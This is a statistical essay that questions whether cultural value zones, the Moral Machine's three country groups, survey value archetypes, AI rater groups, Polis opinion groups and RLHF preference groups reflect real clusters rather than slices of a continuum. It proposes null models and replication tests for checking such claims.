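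A second reply, from Welzel, Lennart Brunkert, Stefan Kruse and Inglehart (2021), is that when nearly everyone in a country chooses the same end of a scale, the answers vary too little to correlate strongly with much else. Armenia's average of 1.13 on homosexuality means that at least 87 percent of Armenians chose the lowest answer. The correlation with a yes-or-no question that splits the country in half could not exceed 0.38, however well people understood both questions. Failing an invariance test therefore does not prove that a question's meaning changed.

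Bart Meuleman and colleagues answered that a strong correlation with democracy does not show that an index is comparable across countries. This objection is hard to avoid in clustering, because an upward bias in one region would shift the whole region together, even if the index still correlated well with democracy worldwide. Neighbouring countries often share a language, and therefore a translation, as well as habits of answering. For instance, survey researchers have often found that Latin Americans choose the ends of rating scales more than East Asians do. This habit could help create a Latin American and a Confucian zone even if the underlying values varied smoothly.

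One way to reduce the problem of translation is to rely less on questionnaires. *Cultural maps of the world* (2014) uses mostly national statistics, including murder rates, teenage births, road deaths and corruption, and still finds clear geographic clusters, which translation can't explain. But murder and road deaths also depend on income and policing, so the clusters are only indirect evidence about values.

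### Neighbouring countries are not separate cases

Galton's problem, which came up earlier with bootstrap samples of countries, affects every map here. Scott Claessens, Thanos Kyritsis and Quentin Atkinson (2023) reviewed 100 highly cited studies of economic development and values across nations and found that few controlled for shared ancestry or location. When they reanalysed 12 published correlations with controls for both, half became compatible with no relationship.

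Cultural zones are hard to test because shared ancestry and contact make nearby countries alike, so almost any border around a region will enclose similar countries. Trade, films and migration also make distant countries more alike, though *Cross national interaction and cultural similarity* (Bonikowski, 2010) describes research showing that people adapt what they import to local ways.

De Benedictis and colleagues come closest to testing the zones. They modelled how much answers differed between all 1,431 pairs of their 54 countries, allowing for each country appearing in many pairs. Countries had more similar answers if they were geographically close, similarly rich, similarly governed or once ruled by the same empire. After accounting for these factors, countries in the same Inglehart–Welzel zone still had more similar answers. This result supports the zones, but it is partly circular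 because researchers had revised the zones' borders while looking at answers to the same questions in the same survey.

Inglehart and Welzel would not want to correct for common ancestry. They argue that cultural change is path dependent, so a Protestant or Confucian past continues to shape values long after people stop attending services. On that view, a zone should capture the similarity between Denmark and Sweden. This is a reasonable account of where zones come from, but if each zone reflects one shared history, then 100 countries provide only eight or nine independent observations of how history shapes values.

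### Which zones recur

| Group | Inglehart–Welzel, 2020 | Schwartz | GLOBE | Ronen and Shenkar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic or Protestant Europe | One zone, with Germany and the Netherlands | Part of Western Europe | Nordic and Germanic separate | Nordic and Germanic separate |
| English-speaking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, very cohesive |
| Latin America | Yes | Yes, without Bolivia and Peru | Yes | No single cohesive cluster |
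| Confucian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, among the least cohesive |
| Arab or Islamic | Merged with Africa | Merged with Africa | Separate | Separate, very cohesive |
| Eastern Europe | Orthodox countries only | Yes | Yes, Catholic and Orthodox together | Yes |

The English-speaking group is the most stable across these four maps, although the 1999–2001 scores would put Britain with continental Europe. The Nordic countries are always grouped together, but the countries grouped with them vary, so "Protestant Europe" is less stable than its Nordic core. Schwartz places the Nordic countries with France and Spain, the Inglehart–Welzel map places them with Germany, and GLOBE gives them their own group.

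The Confucian label appears on every map, and the countries it covers are unusually secular for their income and history. They are less clearly similar to one another. Japan is more than one unit from China and South Korea on the 1999–2001 scores, and earlier studies often put the cluster's members in separate groups. Latin America appears as a region on three maps, but Portugal, Vietnam and Nigeria fell among its members in 1999–2001, and the synthesis of earlier studies did not find it cohesive. The borders between Africa and the Islamic world, and between Catholic and Orthodox Eastern Europe, change from map to map. In the three-zone k-means solution, no regional group has a zone to itself.

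Maps based on managers, teachers and national samples agree, which is evidence that the zones are real because these surveys share few respondents or questions. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had worked blind. Huntington's civilisations guided one map and earlier research guided the assignment of countries on another, so some of the agreement reflects where people expected the borders to be. Zones with matching names can also contain different countries. GLOBE places Austria in its Germanic cluster, while Inglehart and Welzel place it in Catholic Europe.

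Nobody appears to have calculated an adjusted Rand index between these maps for the countries they share, or compared them with maps of simulated countries whose values vary smoothly with wealth, distance and common descent. The evidence so far supports regional similarity in average values, strongest among the English-speaking and Nordic countries, but it doesn't show gaps between regions.

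## The Moral Machine's three groups of countries

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die whichever way it goes. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and reported three groups of countries: Western, Eastern and Southern. They used an algorithm to group the countries, unlike the makers of most cultural maps. They also published their data and several checks on the groups, but none of the checks tested whether the countries lie on a continuum instead of forming separate groups.

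### From dilemmas to groups

The site opened in June 2016 and later ran in ten languages. A session has 13 dilemmas, each with two outcomes shown in pictures. In one, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. Twelve of the dilemmas test preferences about age, sex, fitness, social status, the number of lives, and humans versus pets, with two for each. The site also varies whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, and who dies if the car does nothing.

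For each of these nine factors, the researchers calculated how much more often people spared one side than the other. Worldwide, the probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the elderly, which means people saved the younger group in about three-quarters of the dilemmas between the two.

The researchers kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and standardised the nine scores. They then built a tree with Euclidean distance and Ward linkage. They describe three major clusters at the top of the tree but give no rule for stopping at three.

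| Group | Main members | Less expected members | Preferences compared with the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and most of Europe | Brazil, Vietnam | Stronger for letting the car stay on course |
| Eastern | East Asia and many Islamic countries | North Macedonia, Armenia | Weaker for sparing the young and people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories it once ruled | Hungary, Czechia, Turkey | Stronger for sparing women and the fit, weaker for sparing humans over pets |

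These are differences of degree. National scores for sparing the young run from about 0.4 to 0.6, which means people save the young in roughly 70 percent of such dilemmas in the lowest-scoring countries and 80 percent in the highest. Standardised scores don't show how narrow this range is.

### What the published checks can show

Awad and colleagues first compared Ward linkage with complete linkage, average linkage and k-means, using the Calinski–Harabasz index and the silhouette across a range of cluster numbers. On the Calinski–Harabasz index, Ward linkage scored higher than the other two linkage rules for any number of clusters below 20, but k-means scored higher still. This is expected, because k-means and Ward linkage are both designed to keep within-cluster spread small, which raises the index. On the silhouette, average linkage scored highest for fewer than ten clusters, including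 the three-group solution. The researchers still chose Ward linkage for its overall performance.

Neither score can support a one-group solution, so this comparison could not have shown that countries form a continuum. It also rated the methods without reporting whether they grouped the same countries together, which could be measured with, for example, an adjusted Rand index.

Two further checks reuse the scores that formed the groups. Awad and colleagues took it as validation that countries in the same cluster generally had more strongly correlated profiles, but the algorithm had grouped the countries by the similarity of those profiles. They also plotted the countries on the first two principal components and found that the three groups occupied different areas, which would also happen if the algorithm had divided a single continuous cloud of points into three.

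Most of the paper's correlations between the nine scores are weak, and the strongest, between sparing more people and sparing the young, is 0.65. The first two components therefore account for only about 45 percent of the variance. If the countries formed a single bell-shaped cloud with these correlations, dividing it into three with k-means would leave roughly three-quarters of the spread within the groups. To show that the real groups are tighter than slices of such a cloud, the researchers would have had to run their analysis on data simulated from one.

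The check on language concerns the written description that visitors could open for each dilemma. Its wording might have made people who used the same translation answer alike. The researchers rebuilt the tree without any response for which the visitor had opened the description. The three groups reappeared with small changes, mostly among countries with ties to France, which had also prompted the suspicion about language. This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions did not create the groups, but it isn't a replication, because the remaining responses were also in the first analysis.

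For the last check, the researchers cut the tree into nine clusters and used two scores to compare them with the nine zones of an edition of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Purity is the share of countries that belong to the most common zone in their cluster. Maximum matching pairs each cluster with a different zone so that as many countries as possible fit, and the score is the share that do. Purity was 0.5888 (63 of 107 countries) and maximum matching was 0.5421 (58 countries). Both were far higher than in 1,000 random assignments of countries to clusters.

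The clusters score better than random labels, which shows that moral preferences follow known cultural regions, but a continuum can produce the same result. Suppose countries are spread evenly along a line, without gaps, and nine cultural zones each cover an equal stretch of it. If an algorithm divides the line into nine pieces but places each cut 40 percent of a stretch past the zone boundary, purity and matching would both be 0.64, higher than the real scores.

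The test also concerns nine clusters, not the three in the famous claim. Some of the nine are odd. Brazil is with Poland, Russia and Kazakhstan instead of the rest of Latin America, while Turkey, Azerbaijan and the Philippines are in the mostly Latin American cluster. Kenya has a cluster to itself. Ward linkage usually merges single cases into larger clusters early, so Kenya's measured profile must have been very unusual. According to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, Kenya belongs to the Western group in the three-group version.

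Outside data give better support for the scores themselves. Countries that are culturally closer to the United States in the World Values Survey also have Moral Machine profiles closer to the US profile (a rank correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries). People in more individualistic countries have a stronger preference for saving more lives (a correlation of 0.50). The national scores therefore contain real information about culture. But both correlations describe gradual relationships, which can exist without distinct groups of countries.

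### Small samples and self-selected visitors

The smallest national sample had 101 people and the largest had 448,125, but each country counts equally in the tree. Someone who completes one session judges two dilemmas about age, so 101 people provide about 202 such judgments. The 95 percent margin of error on that country's age score is about 0.12 in either direction, which makes an interval of about 0.24, wider than the range of scores across all countries. In the largest sample, the margin is about 0.002.

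The preference for staying on course is even noisier relative to its range. All 13 dilemmas contribute to it, which reduces the margin of error for 101 people to about 0.05, but national scores range only from about 0 to 0.09. Standardising gives this factor, including its noise, the same weight as the others. The margins would be smaller if people played several sessions, and larger if each person's answers tend to resemble each other. Errors of this size can obscure a real gap between groups, move a country into a different group, or make it an outlier like Kenya.

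A later study from the same website shows how small samples can create apparent national differences. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to three versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death can save five. In "Switch", someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one worker. "Loop" is similar, except that the worker's body stops the trolley. In "Footbridge", someone pushes a large man in front of the trolley.

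People accepted the sacrifice slightly more often in Switch than in Loop. This difference varied considerably among countries with small samples, but the variation shrank as samples grew. For Loop and Footbridge, by contrast, countries with larger samples differed more, so some national differences are real. The study required at least 200 respondents per country, about twice the minimum used for the three groups.

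A hierarchical model could reduce the noise. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) used one on Moral Machine data to infer individuals' principles from a few answers, treating each person as a draw from a group with its own norms. An analyst could similarly treat countries as draws from a worldwide distribution, which would pull the least certain scores toward the world average. Pulling them toward a regional average would be a mistake because it would build the regions into the data before clustering.

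Larger samples would not correct for who chose to visit the site. About 70 percent of the participants were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. If this shifted every country's scores equally, standardising would remove the shift, but it would not remove the effects of selection that differs between countries. For example, the ten languages did not include Turkish, Hindi or Indonesian, so many visitors from Turkey, India and Indonesia had to rely on the pictures or read a foreign language. They were probably less typical of their countries than German visitors were of Germany.

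The measured characteristics seem to matter little. Men's preference for sparing women was only about 0.06 weaker than women's, so a country with 90 percent male visitors would score about 0.02 lower on this preference than one with 60 percent. Awad and colleagues also reweighted the American sample to match census figures on age, sex, income and education. All the worldwide preferences kept their direction and order except the weak one for pedestrians over passengers. The researchers note that they would have to repeat the reweighting for the other 129 countries, and that it assumes visitors resemble non-visitors with the same four characteristics.

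### Reanalyses of the public data

Nobody appears to have published a gap statistic, a bootstrap or a continuous null model for the three groups, although the individual answers are public. A simple way to test for sampling error would be to split each country's respondents randomly in half, build a tree from each set of halves and compare the groups.

Nobody has reported how the three groups change when the statistical model or the minimum sample size changes. The closest evidence comes from a dispute over the 42-country study, which had found that people are less accepting of sacrificing one person to save several in societies where it is hard to replace friends and partners. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson reanalysed the data with a different model and kept the countries that had fewer than 200 respondents. The relationship disappeared for Switch and Loop and grew stronger for Footbridge.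 In *Reply to Claessens et al*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that this might be right and called the two models "two distant points in the multiverse of possible analyses". The dispute was about a correlation rather than clusters, but it shows that results from this website can depend on both choices.

### How later research used the groups

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries for *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* and tested their hypotheses separately in the Eastern, Southern and Western groups. They took the grouping as given and planned their sample sizes around it. In all three groups, people found it less acceptable to kill one person to save several if the killer had to use physical force, so this effect doesn't depend on whether the groups are real.

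For their second result, they found strong evidence in the Western group that force matters more when the death is intended, but inconclusive evidence in the other two groups. They had calculated that they needed 1,800 people per group. After exclusions, the main trolley analysis had 2,971 in the Western group, 690 in the Southern and 323 in the Eastern. The estimated effect was nearly as large in the Southern group as in the Western one (1.00 and 1.23 points on a nine-point scale), so the weaker evidence in the Southern group probably reflects its smaller sample. The estimate in the Eastern group was close to zero.

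The label "Southern" is also misleading in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. The country list in its supplement follows the Moral Machine in placing France, Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia in the Southern group and Brazil in the Western group. Of the 5,333 people recruited for the Southern group, 53 percent were in those four European countries, 26 percent were in Turkey and only 16 percent were in Latin America. The Southern results therefore mostly reflect people outside Latin America.

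The 42-country study grouped its countries by continent, not into the three groups, and its results suggest caution about treating the East as a single group. Americans accepted the sacrifice much more often than Chinese or Japanese respondents did, but the United States was among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least accepting Eastern ones. Awad and colleagues warn that earlier comparisons of these countries may have exaggerated the difference between East and West, and they found large variation within Asia. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* leaves this variation out of its summary of the study, which reports significantly lower acceptance in Eastern countries than in Western ones.

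Sołoducha's *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project* uses the project's results to argue for a "clustered" version of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. This design would need evidence of separate clusters, or at least a reason to use a few groups rather than adjusting by degree.

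Using each country's own scores avoids the problem. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) does this for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, with scores rescaled so that the lowest of 117 countries gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

| Preference | United States (Western) | Mexico (Southern) | China (Eastern) | Japan (Eastern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
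| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Sparing people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

On these three preferences combined, the United States and Mexico, which are in different groups, are closer together (Euclidean distance 0.19) than China and Japan, which are in the same group (0.28). The other six preferences must help to separate the United States from Mexico in the full analysis, so the group labels would be little help to anyone who cares mainly about these three.

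## Types of people and groups of raters

Country averages hide most of the variation in values, so some researchers instead group individual survey respondents, or the raters who label data and judge the output of AI systems. Surveys usually have large samples and nearly complete answers. Rating data are often sparse, and raters differ in strictness and care, so a clustering algorithm can separate raters for reasons unrelated to their values.

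### Five archetypes in the World Values Survey

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped about 95,000 respondents from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey to get a human baseline for language models, and reported five "archetypes".

| Archetype | Share, % | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1 | High stimulation and self-direction |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4 | Low on all ten values |
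| Conventional Authority | 14.4 | High power, almost no stimulation |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7 | High power and self-direction |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5 | Very high stimulation, power and self-direction |

The scores on Schwartz's ten values come from ordinary survey questions. Five language models assigned each question to the values it measures by majority vote. All five assigned the question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, which lie on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle. Benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to us, seems a better fit. Because the answer counts fully towards both scores, someone who values friends gets a higher score on two values that should conflict. If many questions count towards several values, the ten scores will tend to rise and fall together.

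Zhang and colleagues describe no centring or other correction for response style, which makes their clusters more likely to reflect how high people score overall. If all ten scores correlated at 0.5, overall level would account for 55 percent of the total variance, so an algorithm would mainly separate high scorers from low scorers. The Quiet Conformist type, which scores low on everything, resembles the groups that Toffalini and colleagues obtained from a single simulated population. The most extreme type, the Dynamic Challenger, is concentrated in South America and Eastern Europe. Latin Americans' tendency to choose the ends of rating scales could explain part of that pattern.

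Two of the labels are also hard to interpret. The description of the Curious Idealist mentions stimulation and self-direction, but the three leading values the paper lists for that type are power, universalism and conformity. For the Driven Achiever, the paper lists universalism, tradition and conformity.

To find the types, the researchers drew a stratified random sample of 20,000 respondents and built a tree from their scores. They chose five groups by inspecting the tree and report that the silhouette supported this choice. The methods section omits the silhouette's value, the distance measure and the linkage rule, and refers readers to the supplement for the settings. The silhouette is undefined for a single group, so it cannot show whether one group would fit better than five.

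The researchers then gave each of the roughly 75,000 other respondents the type of the most similar person in the sample. This step doesn't test the types, but the survey is large enough to test them. The researchers could draw four separate samples of 20,000, build a tree from each, use each tree to label all the respondents, and use the adjusted Rand index to measure how closely the labels agree. They could then repeat the analysis on answers simulated from a continuous factor model.

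The paper's description of its data counts against separate types. The paper describes the human population in a UMAP plot as a "broad, densely interconnected manifold", meaning a cloud without breaks, and then identifies "five discrete human values archetypes" within it. UMAP tends to exaggerate gaps, so a connected cloud is some evidence that the scores have no wide gaps, although the method can also hide small groups. The five types may still be useful summaries of different parts of the cloud.

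### How many types of Europeans

Researchers have studied types of Europeans for longer, using the 21 questions about Schwartz's values in the European Social Survey. In *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013) fitted latent class models to the answers of 61,299 people in 33 countries and found six types. The version they published in 2015, under the same title, covers 29 countries and has five types. Schmidt and colleagues settled on eight types in their analysis of 41,293 Europeans, mentioned earlier.

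| Analysis | Treatment of response style | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Magun and colleagues, 2013 | Subtracted each person's average | 6 |
| Magun and colleagues, 2015 | Added a response-style term to the model | 5 |
| Schmidt and colleagues, 2021 | Made no correction | 8 |

The analyses also differ in their countries and survey years, so response style may not explain the whole difference. But when Schmidt and colleagues centred their data in a test run, the best number of types fell. They suggest that some of their eight types consist of people who tend to give high or low ratings, and they consider it debatable whether to remove such differences before clustering.

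The 2013 analysis used six classes because adding a seventh did not significantly improve the fit in a likelihood-ratio test. This test only compares models with different numbers of classes, so it can't show whether classes describe people better than a continuum does.

In the larger models of Schmidt and colleagues, the same test first failed at the ninth class, which supports eight classes. But it then favoured eleven classes over ten, and passed at some larger numbers, including sixteen. BIC never reached a minimum, and adding the twentieth class, the most the researchers tried, still lowered it by 5,693 points. The Davies–Bouldin index favoured eight, but it can only compare solutions with two or more groups.

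This kind of disagreement would arise if people's values varied along a continuum. Suppose people's priorities were spread evenly around Schwartz's circle, so that each person cared most about one direction and least about the opposite one. Dividing the circle into four equal arcs would leave 19 percent of the variation within the groups, compared with 12 percent for five arcs, 9 percent for six and 5 percent for eight. Any of these divisions would give sensible profiles, such as people who prize openness or people who prize tradition, and a larger sample would justify more groups.

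The largest of the six types in the 2013 analysis, with 38 percent of Europeans, has the weakest preferences. Its members' centred scores average 0.7 points from zero, compared with 1.5 in the type with the strongest preferences. Magun and colleagues accept that both types probably reflect response styles, but argue that they are still meaningful because members rate some values above their personal average and others below it. This is a fair reply to the objection that the answers reflect only response style, but it does not show that people with weak and strong preferences are separate kinds, because the strength of preferences can vary by degree.

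Every type appears in every country, but the shares differ widely. A type that puts concern for others far above personal success includes 36 percent of people in France and 4 percent in Russia. Such gaps could also arise if people differed only by degree. If the type were just the top 15 percent of Europeans on a score with a bell-shaped distribution, France's average would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations above the European average and Russia's about 0.7 below.

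The types have had one substantial replication test. Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014), in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, compared survey rounds from 2008, 2010 and 2012, with 155,467 respondents in total. They found five classes with similar profiles in all three rounds, and they could hold some of the answer probabilities within the classes equal across rounds. The share of each country's respondents in each class also stayed fairly stable. They conclude that the classification "reflects the natural structure of European societies".

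The replication shows that the five types aren't an accident of one sample. But the rounds used the same 21 questions in mostly the same countries, two years apart, and the slices of the height curve would also replicate under those conditions. As a second argument, Rudnev and colleagues report that the share of people in the type that combines openness with concern for others tracked economic development more closely than any single value did. But that type draws on several values at once, so a fairer comparison would be with a continuous score that combines the same values.

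A typology can also describe each person as a mixture of extreme profiles instead of a member of one group. A respondent might be 60 percent one profile and 40 percent another. *Whose Values Support European Institutions?* takes this approach and finds that most people lean towards the conservative profiles. Mixtures keep the readable labels of a typology without assigning each person to a single type, though the analyst still has to choose the number of profiles. *Predictive Evaluation of Human Value Segmentations* suggests choosing the number of classes by how well the model predicts held-out answers. That guards against fitting noise, but splitting a continuum into more classes can also improve prediction.

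### Raters grouped by age, gender and country

Companies pay people to judge whether an AI system's answers are safe, offensive or helpful, and they often use the majority's judgment as the correct label. If raters disagree because they belong to groups with different values, the majority label hides the smaller groups' views. Researchers can define the groups in advance, such as by age or country, or form them by clustering the ratings. In either case, they need to test whether the groups relate to the ratings, and if they formed the groups by clustering, they also need a null model.

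*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides data that suit both approaches. In the smaller of its two collections, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe". After excluding unreliable raters, the researchers had 104 ratings of every conversation. Just over 60 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

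In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used these ratings to test groups defined in advance. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. They then divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

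To test the ratio, they randomly reassigned the raters' demographic profiles many times while leaving every rating in place. This keeps the differences between raters and between conversations, and removes only the link between the ratings and age, gender and ethnicity. Like the other tests that shuffle outside labels, this test can't show that the raters form separate clusters.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Ratio |
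|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Age and gender alone made no significant difference. Some combinations of ethnicity and gender did, but only the ratio for white men and the agreement between Latine women and everyone else remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The groups are also very small. Even Latine women, the most cohesive group, disagreed with each other 76 percent as often as expected by chance, so membership in the group is a weak predictor of a rater's judgments.

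Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the white men's cohesion to their strong preference for "safe", which the men chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for all raters. A shared preference does raise simple agreement. Two people who label at random but choose "safe" three-quarters of the time will agree on 62.5 percent of conversations, compared with 56 percent if they choose it two-thirds of the time. But their alpha will be zero in both cases, because alpha corrects for the shared preference. The preference therefore can't fully explain the white men's higher alpha.

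The measure also affects which groups look cohesive. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed most by alpha, while white raters agreed most by the average size of the majority. White raters as a whole had one of the lowest alphas, at 0.145.

Country differences were clearer in a second dataset, D3, where 4,309 people in eight world regions rated social media posts for offensiveness. The ratio was significantly above 1 in six regions, and remained so after correction for multiple tests in three: sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22). But alpha within a region never exceeded 0.143, so most of the disagreement was between people from the same region.

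### How little demographics predict

A difference between groups can be statistically significant and still be useless for predicting individuals' answers. Suppose 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of another call a post offensive. With 500 raters in each group, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the best guess for any rater is still "not offensive", whichever group the rater belongs to.

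Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographic information helps predict individual raters' judgments. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), they trained models to predict how individual raters would judge toxic comments. Adding a component for each rater's demographic group did not significantly improve the predictions. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), they trained language models on raters' demographic details. This did improve predictions, but mostly because the models learned to recognise individual raters by their combination of details, rather than learning patterns shared across a group.

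These results are evidence against using demographic groups as a substitute for individual views. They don't rule out other kinds of groups, since people of the same age and gender could still split into two groups with different views. Researchers have to cluster the ratings to find such groups.

### Strict, careless and sparse raters

Two studies from 2020 formed groups from the ratings themselves. Akhtar, Basile and Patti divided people who had labelled hate speech into groups and trained a separate classifier on each group's labels. Wich, Al Kuwatly and Groh linked annotators who tended to agree, ran a community detection algorithm on the resulting network, and compared classifiers trained on each community's labels. If classifiers trained on such groups predict better, the annotators differ systematically. Community detection usually finds communities in random networks too, so the groups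 need to be compared with those found in data that have no real groups.

Differences in strictness are the most obvious source of false groups. Suppose raters A and B rank every conversation in the same order of severity, but A flags the worst 20 percent and B flags the worst 60 percent. They disagree on 40 percent of the conversations. Rater C flags 20 percent at random and disagrees with A on only 32 percent. An algorithm that counts disagreements will group A with C rather than B, even though A and B have the same priorities.

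Correlation distance correctly places A closer to B than to C, since the correlation is 0.41 between A and B and zero between A and C. But it still makes A and B look far from identical, because two yes-or-no lists with such different totals cannot correlate more strongly. Strictness may also be part of a person's values, since someone who cares a great deal about preventing harm may flag more. That person and someone who reads the instructions more literally can't be told apart from the ratings alone.

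Careless raters can form the tightest cluster in the data. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of their 123 raters, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. Any two raters who mark everything "safe" are at distance zero, so they will cluster together in every bootstrap sample that includes them both. But removing such raters may also remove a few who sincerely found nothing unsafe. The researchers say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error, poor task design and poor material.

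Sparse ratings also make agreement between raters hard to measure. If two raters truly agree 60 percent of the time but share only ten conversations, their observed agreement can easily be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. If they share all 350, the range is 55 to 65 percent. In the larger DICES collection, each of the 173 raters saw only part of the 990 conversations, so some pairs overlap much less than others.

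In D3, an extreme case, raters worked on batches of 35 posts, and the totals imply about one batch per person. Two raters picked at random had less than a 1 percent chance of sharing any posts, so nobody can measure the distance between most pairs directly. An algorithm that treats missing ratings as answers will tend to group raters by batch. Filling the blanks with each post's average instead pulls people with few ratings towards the centre, where they can look like a group of moderates.

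### A null model for ratings

A suitable null model should contain no groups but keep each rater's strictness, each item's average and the pattern of missing ratings. For yes-or-no labels, a simple version adds a strictness value for the rater to a severity value for the item and converts the sum into the probability of a flag. The analyst fits this model to the real ratings, simulates new labels only where a real rating exists, and runs the whole cluster analysis on the simulated tables.

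Swapping ratings has much the same effect without a formula. The analyst finds two raters who both rated the same two items, where one flagged only the first item and the other only the second, and swaps their flags. This leaves both raters' totals, both items' totals and all the blanks unchanged. After many thousands of swaps, the table contains no shared opinions beyond those explained by the raters' strictness and the items' severity.

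| Null model | What it keeps | What can beat it without clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the ratings of each item among its raters | Item averages and blanks | Differences in strictness |
| Strictness plus severity, or swapped ratings | Both sets of averages and blanks | Any smooth difference in priorities |
| The same, plus continuous dimensions of opinion | Also the correlations between raters | A poorly chosen number or shape of dimensions |

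The last row matters most for claims about types. Raters might range smoothly from those who worry mainly about hate speech to those who worry mainly about medical misinformation. Their ratings would look more clustered than ratings generated from strictness and severity alone, even with no gap along the range. The analyst can add one or more continuous opinions to the null model, let each item depend on them to a different degree, and check whether adding groups still improves the model.

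Because all 104 DICES raters rated every conversation, an analyst could also cluster them on 175 conversations and check whether members of the same cluster agree on the other 175. Both halves have the same raters, so no new people need to be assigned to clusters. Differences in strictness and continuous variation in opinion would also carry over to the second half, so the result still needs to be compared with the null model. With only 104 raters, the test would detect only well-separated groups.

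### Opinion groups in Polis

Polis, an open-source tool for online consultations, clusters people while they are still voting. Small, Björkegren and colleagues describe the method in *Polis* (2021).

1. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's.
2. The software fills in missing votes with each statement's average and uses PCA to place participants on a two-dimensional map.
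3. It moves people who cast few votes outwards, to offset the pull of the filled-in votes.
4. It runs k-means on the map for a small range of group numbers, starting at two, and keeps the number with the highest silhouette.

Polis therefore reports at least two opinion groups in every consultation, even if opinions form a single cloud. Clustering on two dimensions also makes the groups look more compact than they are in the full set of votes. The correction in the third step is only partial, so people who vote little can still look more moderate than they are. It multiplies a person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of statements to votes that person cast. Someone who votes on a random quarter of the statements would on average land a quarter as far from the centre as if they had voted on all of them, and the correction raises this to half.

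The software changes the displayed number of groups only after a new number has scored best several times in a row, which keeps the display from switching back and forth as votes come in. This rule is not a bootstrap, and it doesn't compare the groups with a continuum.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis for *Collective Constitutional AI*, an experiment in which members of the public helped write the principles for training a language model. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. If the votes had been spread evenly over all the statements, two participants would typically have both voted on only one statement. Moderators removed some statements, which increased the overlap. Polis found two opinion groups, although participants broadly agreed on most statements.

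The experiment used the groups to favour statements that both groups supported. Polis calculates a statement's group-aware consensus by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it, with a small adjustment for groups with few votes. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other 300. A statement with 90 percent support in the large group and 50 percent in the small one scores 0.45, while a statement with 70 percent support in both scores 0.49. The second statement scores higher, although 70 percent of all participants support it, compared with 78 percent for the first.

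This is a constructive use of clusters in Hennig's sense, and it can work without a gap between the groups. Splitting a continuum in two still protects the people on each side from being outvoted by the other. The protection is weaker for people at the far ends, because a group's average can hide strong opposition from a tenth of its members. We would need further evidence to claim that the American public holds two distinct sets of views about AI, starting with a test that allows for there being only one group.

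### Preference groups in alignment training

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual method fits one reward model to all raters. If half of them prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, that model may learn that length doesn't matter, which is wrong for both groups.

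Some methods assume a fixed number of preference groups. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues learn several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best fits their choices. They then train the language model to do as well as possible for the worst-served group. The developer chooses the number of groups, which determines whom the method protects. If preferences form a single bell curve and the developer uses two groups, each group's centre is 0.8 standard deviations from the overall average. A person two standard deviations from that average is still 1.2 standard deviations from the centre of their own group.

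Several reward models can predict choices better than one even when raters don't fall into distinct types. If raters vary along a single dimension with a bell-shaped distribution, two groups capture 64 percent of the variation between them, three capture 81 percent, four capture 88 percent and five capture 92 percent. A developer may reasonably choose three or four reward models based on these figures, but the improvement over one model is not evidence that there are three or four types of raters.

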